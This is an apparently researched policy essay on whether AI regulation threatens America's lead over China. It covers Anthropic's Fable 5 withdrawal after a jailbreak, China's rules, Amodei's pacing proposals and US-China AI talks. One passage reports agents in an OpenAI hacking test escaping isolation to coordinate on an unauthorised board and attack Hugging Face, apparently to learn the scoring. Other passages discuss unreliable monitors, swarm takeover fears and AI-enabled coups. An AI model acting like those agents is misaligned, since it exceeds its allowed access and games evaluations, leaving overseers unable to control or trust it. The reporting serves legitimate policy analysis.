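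Krishnan is right that delay can be a bigger burden than salaries, and the lab staff Alexander consulted had told him the same. But Krishnan does not measure the delay at Facebook, and he accepts that the lawyers also prevent expensive mistakes. His point about hiring is weaker, since a reader replied that many strong researchers he knew had moved to Anthropic, which is known for its concern with safety. Krishnan's worry that rules will accumulate is harder to dismiss, because Alexander's own estimate doubles when he includes the next round of demands. Even so, Krishnan ended undecided, writing that the result depends on how fast AI improves, how quickly China can catch up and which rules America adopts. He added that most rules proposed at the time did not yet seem seriously damaging.

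Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks the whole idea that giving up regulation buys security. He argues that it rests on three assumptions:

1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules cost enough time or money to matter in the race.
3. Reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

The second assumption, which he confusingly labels "low drag", is that rules cause a lot of drag. His best evidence against it comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms try out new products under supervision, and those firms won approval 40 per cent faster than usual. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. He also cites a meta-analysis that found that strict but flexible environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.

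This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Abiri's. The British and American cases compare a slow regulator with a faster one, whereas AI developers would mostly be moving from few rules to more. One of his supposedly AI-specific findings, that investors want clear rules, comes from a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. He also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, Andreessen's favourite example, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. Good design can greatly reduce the cost of rules, but this evidence doesn't show that it can eliminate that cost.

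His argument about durability also works against him in one respect. If leads last only months, they are worth less, and America should sacrifice less safety for them. But a one-month delay uses up a larger share of a six-month lead than of a five-year one.

Simple arithmetic shows which kinds of rules could matter. Suppose America has seven times China's compute and a six-month lead, and that the lead would stay the same without new rules.

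- **A 1 per cent rise in training costs.** The same budget now buys slightly less training, and the advantage falls from 7.00 to 1 to 6.93 to 1.
- **A month of testing before every release.** Each model reaches the public a month late. If the company keeps working on the next model in the meantime, the delay is still one month after five years.
- **A lasting 10 per cent slowdown.** America loses 1.2 months of progress every year. If China keeps its pace, the six-month lead is gone in five years.

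The claim is therefore a weak argument against testing and disclosure, and a stronger one against rules that slow development year after year. In September 2026, several heads of American AI companies themselves called for slower development, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. The illustration may exaggerate the danger of slowing down, because Chinese labs that learn from American models would then have less to learn from. It would understate the danger if tests took longer with each new model, because the delay would then accumulate.

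### The rules China imposes on its own developers

The claim also assumes that Chinese companies face no such burdens. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sacks praised Trump for revoking President Biden's order on AI. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not.

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer it to the public must register their algorithms with the government, pass a security assessment and make sure their models respect "core socialist values". Regulators first proposed stricter rules, including a licence for every service before launch, but dropped them because Beijing wanted the industry to grow. Abiri thinks Chinese officials relax their rules because they, too, fear losing the race.

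The search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Approvals later became much faster, and Abiri says most leading models got through within weeks once the paperwork was standard. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. China narrowed the gap on those tests even though its developers needed approval before release and American developers did not. This doesn't prove that approval is harmless, since Chinese developers might have moved faster without it. Much of the Chinese system also exists to control political speech rather than to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

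The Chinese government also slows its developers in other ways. Dan Wang notes that it restricts their use of Nvidia chips because it wants them to buy Chinese ones, which are worse. Chinese founders also remember what happened to Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, when Beijing cracked down on technology companies in 2020. If the American government adopted testing rules, its companies would be competing with Chinese companies that also face government restrictions.

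### When the Trump administration pulled Anthropic's best models

In June 2026 the United States went much further than any of the safety bills. Anthropic had said that its Mythos models were too good at hacking for general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to everyone. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"). *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with the White House about something else. Officials referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

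That evening the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Nolan, this was the first time the American government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

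Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reason for the directive. The company said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. It argued that no developer could release a new model under that standard. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but under a law with a clear and fair process.

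The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Fable 5 became available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

Accelerationists and their allies split over the order. Sacks, who by then had left his White House job for the president's science council, defended it in a post that the newsletter thezvi reprinted. He said Anthropic had itself called for Mythos to be regulated as a dangerous cyber tool and had then refused a reasonable request to fix the flaw. He did not mention China, although he had attacked Biden's much milder order for ignoring it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes most AI regulation, was more consistent. He had little sympathy for Anthropic, but he called the action "truly outrageous" and wrote,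 "We're moving backwards now." Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said Andreessen had found the export controls "based", internet slang for admirable. Ball's account is hostile, so it should carry less weight than a statement from Andreessen himself.

Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) accused the investors who had backed Trump of hypocrisy, because some defended the order and others kept quiet. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argued that they had got the opposite of what they backed him for. Hypocrisy doesn't make the original claim false, but anyone who really believed that a duty to report safety tests would endanger America's lead should have been alarmed when the government took a leading company's best models off the market.

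There is little sign that America lost its lead because of the withdrawal. OpenAI and Google could still sell their models, and five months later Dan Wang still put the lead at six months or more, though his estimate is too rough to detect a loss of a few weeks. Uncertainty may be the greater harm. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch, then had to withdraw it within four days over a concern that the letter did not explain in detail. Companies can't plan for an order like that the way they can for a month of required testing. This fits Krishnan's argument that legal doubt does more harm than paperwork, and Abiri's that clear rules with fixed deadlines can be less burdensome than improvised ones.

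In late June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the government, and OpenAI did so. Trump had also signed an order that lets developers submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days of security checks before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the tests are classified. Techdirt reports that some critics expect the secrecy to help large companies at the expense of small ones. Andreessen said in 2023 that regulation would have the same effect.

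## Would an American lead keep people safe?

If regulation shrinks America's lead, that matters only as far as the lead protects people. Many people outside Andreessen's circle believe it does. Anthropic wants far more regulation of AI than he does, yet it has made some of the best arguments for staying ahead.

### The case for a lead

In a paper on two scenarios for the AI contest in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the technology's rules and norms. They could do this without a treaty, because a country that builds its public services on American models also gets the safeguards that American developers put into them, including limits on what a government may ask a model to do.

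The country that leads in AI also gains military and economic power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in a June 2026 policy essay about the company's Mythos Preview model. He wrote that the model's skill at hacking proved that AI models were now strategically important to nations and could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. Anthropic held the model back, but a government that wanted to break into other countries' power grids might have kept it secret and used it.

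A leader can also keep tools of surveillance and coercion from an authoritarian state. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment was the most important factor within America's control that could let China close the gap. Withholding chips works better against future tools than present ones, because China already has facial recognition but would need a great deal of compute for AI that reads and judges the messages of a billion people.

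The last argument is that a lead would give America time to work on safety. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei said that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that on making its own systems safe. If China were level with America, he said, Americans would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them. This is a better argument than Andreessen's because it holds even if AI is dangerous.

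In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. He asks which capabilities America must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, minerals and allies matter too. The answer probably differs by field. In hacking, a lead of a few months could be enough, since one unknown flaw can open thousands of systems. In a war over Taiwan, ships and missiles would matter more, and they take years to build.

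### AI that its makers cannot control

An American lead does not protect anyone from a system that its developers cannot control. Andreessen has argued that developers can control their systems. In 2023 he told the Senate that the "blackbox" problem, the inability to explain how a model reaches its answers, had been solved.

It had not been, and three years later it still isn't. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. His team is shifting to work that can improve safety within 18 months. It has made progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

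American models have broken into other people's computers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times had found that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before.

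America was ahead when these incidents happened, and a longer lead would not have prevented them. The best reply is that someone will build such systems anyway, and an American accident is more likely to become public. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, and METR was able to investigate and publish its findings. A Chinese lab under orders to keep quiet might have hidden similar incidents. A country with a comfortable lead also has time to stop and fix a fault, which is harder when a rival is a week behind, but this helps only if the country does stop.

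### Is China in the same race?

In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues that Americans have described China as racing to superintelligence for a decisive advantage without much evidence that its government was doing so. The description can then become true, because Chinese leaders have reason to start racing if American leaders say that the winner will dominate the world and cut off China's access to chips to make sure they win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also criticises the belief, common among American policymakers, that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins.

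China's published plans mostly support him. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 focuses on putting AI to use, with targets for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, likewise include using AI throughout industry, public services and government. China's chip purchases also support him. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two or three years would probably want every chip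 it could get.

Chinese companies have larger aims. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said since 2023 that his lab's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, told the company's Apsara conference that AGI was only the beginning and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. These companies may reach their goals regardless of the five-year plan, and Beijing could quickly adopt those goals if the companies came close. Official plans also contain little about the military's intentions.

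Calling the race a "fiction" is therefore too strong for Chinese companies, though it is about right for what the Chinese government has published. American talk of a race did not create DeepSeek's ambitions, but it could affect how much the Chinese state spends on them and whether Beijing believes an American offer to slow down.

### Giving the models away

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performs close to the frontier, and American companies disagreed about how to respond. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, argued that open models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. He got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Three days later Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls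 on the chips and distillation that help China build strong open models. He did not ask for a blanket ban on open weights.

Wanting America to dominate AI conflicts with wanting it to publish its models, because Chinese labs can download an American open-weight model as easily as anyone else. They don't need to smuggle chips to train it or distil it through thousands of fake accounts. If a lead protects people by denying China certain capabilities, publishing models with those capabilities removes that protection.

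The letter's supporters can reply that this depends on which model a company publishes. An American model no better than Kimi K3 gives Chinese labs little they don't already have, and it gives a hospital in Kenya or a ministry in Brazil an alternative to the Chinese one. If the contest is over whose AI the world uses, as Andreessen now says, publishing such a model helps America. But this argument doesn't justify publishing the best American models. It also doesn't address criminals, who can strip the safeguards from any open model, and the developer can't monitor or recall a model after publishing it. Huang also had a commercial interest in the answer, because open models give people everywhere a reason to buy Nvidia's chips.

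### Power in American hands

Americans can abuse power too. According to Axios, Huang and Zuckerberg both fear that a small group of gatekeepers will control AI, and the group they worry about is largely American. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed how quickly the government can already act. That order was aimed at security, but a later administration could use the same power to punish a company for its models' output about the president.

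Supporters of an American lead usually answer that America has courts, a free press, competing companies and elections. In November 2026, American voters gave both houses of Congress to the president's opponents, which Chinese citizens have no way to do. This answer may be enough for someone choosing between the two governments as they are now.

AI could weaken those protections, however. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has always needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or leak. Advanced AI could do their work and would not refuse if someone had trained it to be loyal to one leader. The superiority that supporters of a lead want increases this danger, because nobody could stop a government or company that was far ahead of everyone else. An American lead over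 China is therefore safer if several American companies share it and rules ensure that outsiders can check what each has built.

### Pacing the frontier

Until 2026, most people who wanted to slow AI down were outside the companies building it. On 28 July that year, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control.

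Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September. He had thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

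Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei still wants to keep the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He now wants a law that would make companies wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and delay one large training run by six weeks.

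Those delays are small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to the wait throughout. The delayed training run would set it back by only two or three days, because other research would continue. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that Amodei's first steps threaten America's lead much less than one might expect from the word "slowdown".

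David Sacks replied to Amodei that the labs were free to slow themselves down. When six companies signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September, promising outside evaluators and independent board oversight, Sacks said on X that they were "accepting responsibility". Amodei also signed, but called it only "a start". Sacks is right that no law forces a company to train its next model this month, but a company that slows alone loses customers and researchers to those that don't, and the danger remains. The companies would have to slow together, and agreeing to do so may break competition law.

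Huang advised running as fast as possible. Andreessen had already rejected any pause in his 2023 manifesto. Under the e/acc principles that Verdon helped write, a lab's choice to slow down is one more market experiment, but a government slowdown of all labs is the central control he warned against. Wang moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position in November, when he praised Meta's delay of its own model.

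Some accelerationist arguments favour pacing AI development. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Venkatesh Rao, 2026) adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The original means that soldiers who hurry make mistakes that waste more time than hurrying saves. AI already has examples of this. The White House pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 over a jailbreak, and in September Sam Altman delayed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Someone who wants AI to advance quickly for decades has good reason to avoid an accident that turns the public against it.

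### Widen the lead or spend it?

Amodei and Sacks both want America ahead in AI, but they disagree about what to do with the lead. Sacks and Huang would keep extending it, while Amodei would use some of it to make AI safe.

In 2025, Amodei imagined spending six months of a two-year lead on safety work. If the lead is only six to nine months, as Dan Wang estimates, that work would use up most or all of it. His solution is to hold China back while America slows. He wants to keep export controls, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he also backs three bills that would restrict chips further. This would suit Anthropic, which would face weaker Chinese competitors and equally slow American ones. Amodei's position is still more consistent than that of Huang, who wanted both speed and chip sales to China.

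Lifland thinks even this is not enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead, so he thinks America needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing.

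America would risk giving up part of its lead before getting anything in return. China might also sign an agreement and then cheat, which is why Amodei stresses verification. But Beijing has little reason to trust an offer to slow down from a country that is still speeding up. Much depends on how long alignment takes. Amodei's plan might work with strong export controls if one or two years are enough, but no lead that anyone expects America to have would last ten.

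### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, though not about slowing its development. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was not clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

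Even a vague channel could be useful, for example if a swarm of agents escaped from an American lab and got into Chinese government computers, because Beijing would need to learn quickly that it was an accident. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

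Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not start major military actions by itself. The Chinese foreign ministry said Xi asked for the two countries to keep AI under human control, but it described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump also said at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

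Neither government has offered to slow down. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to stop Chinese companies renting advanced computing power abroad. Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
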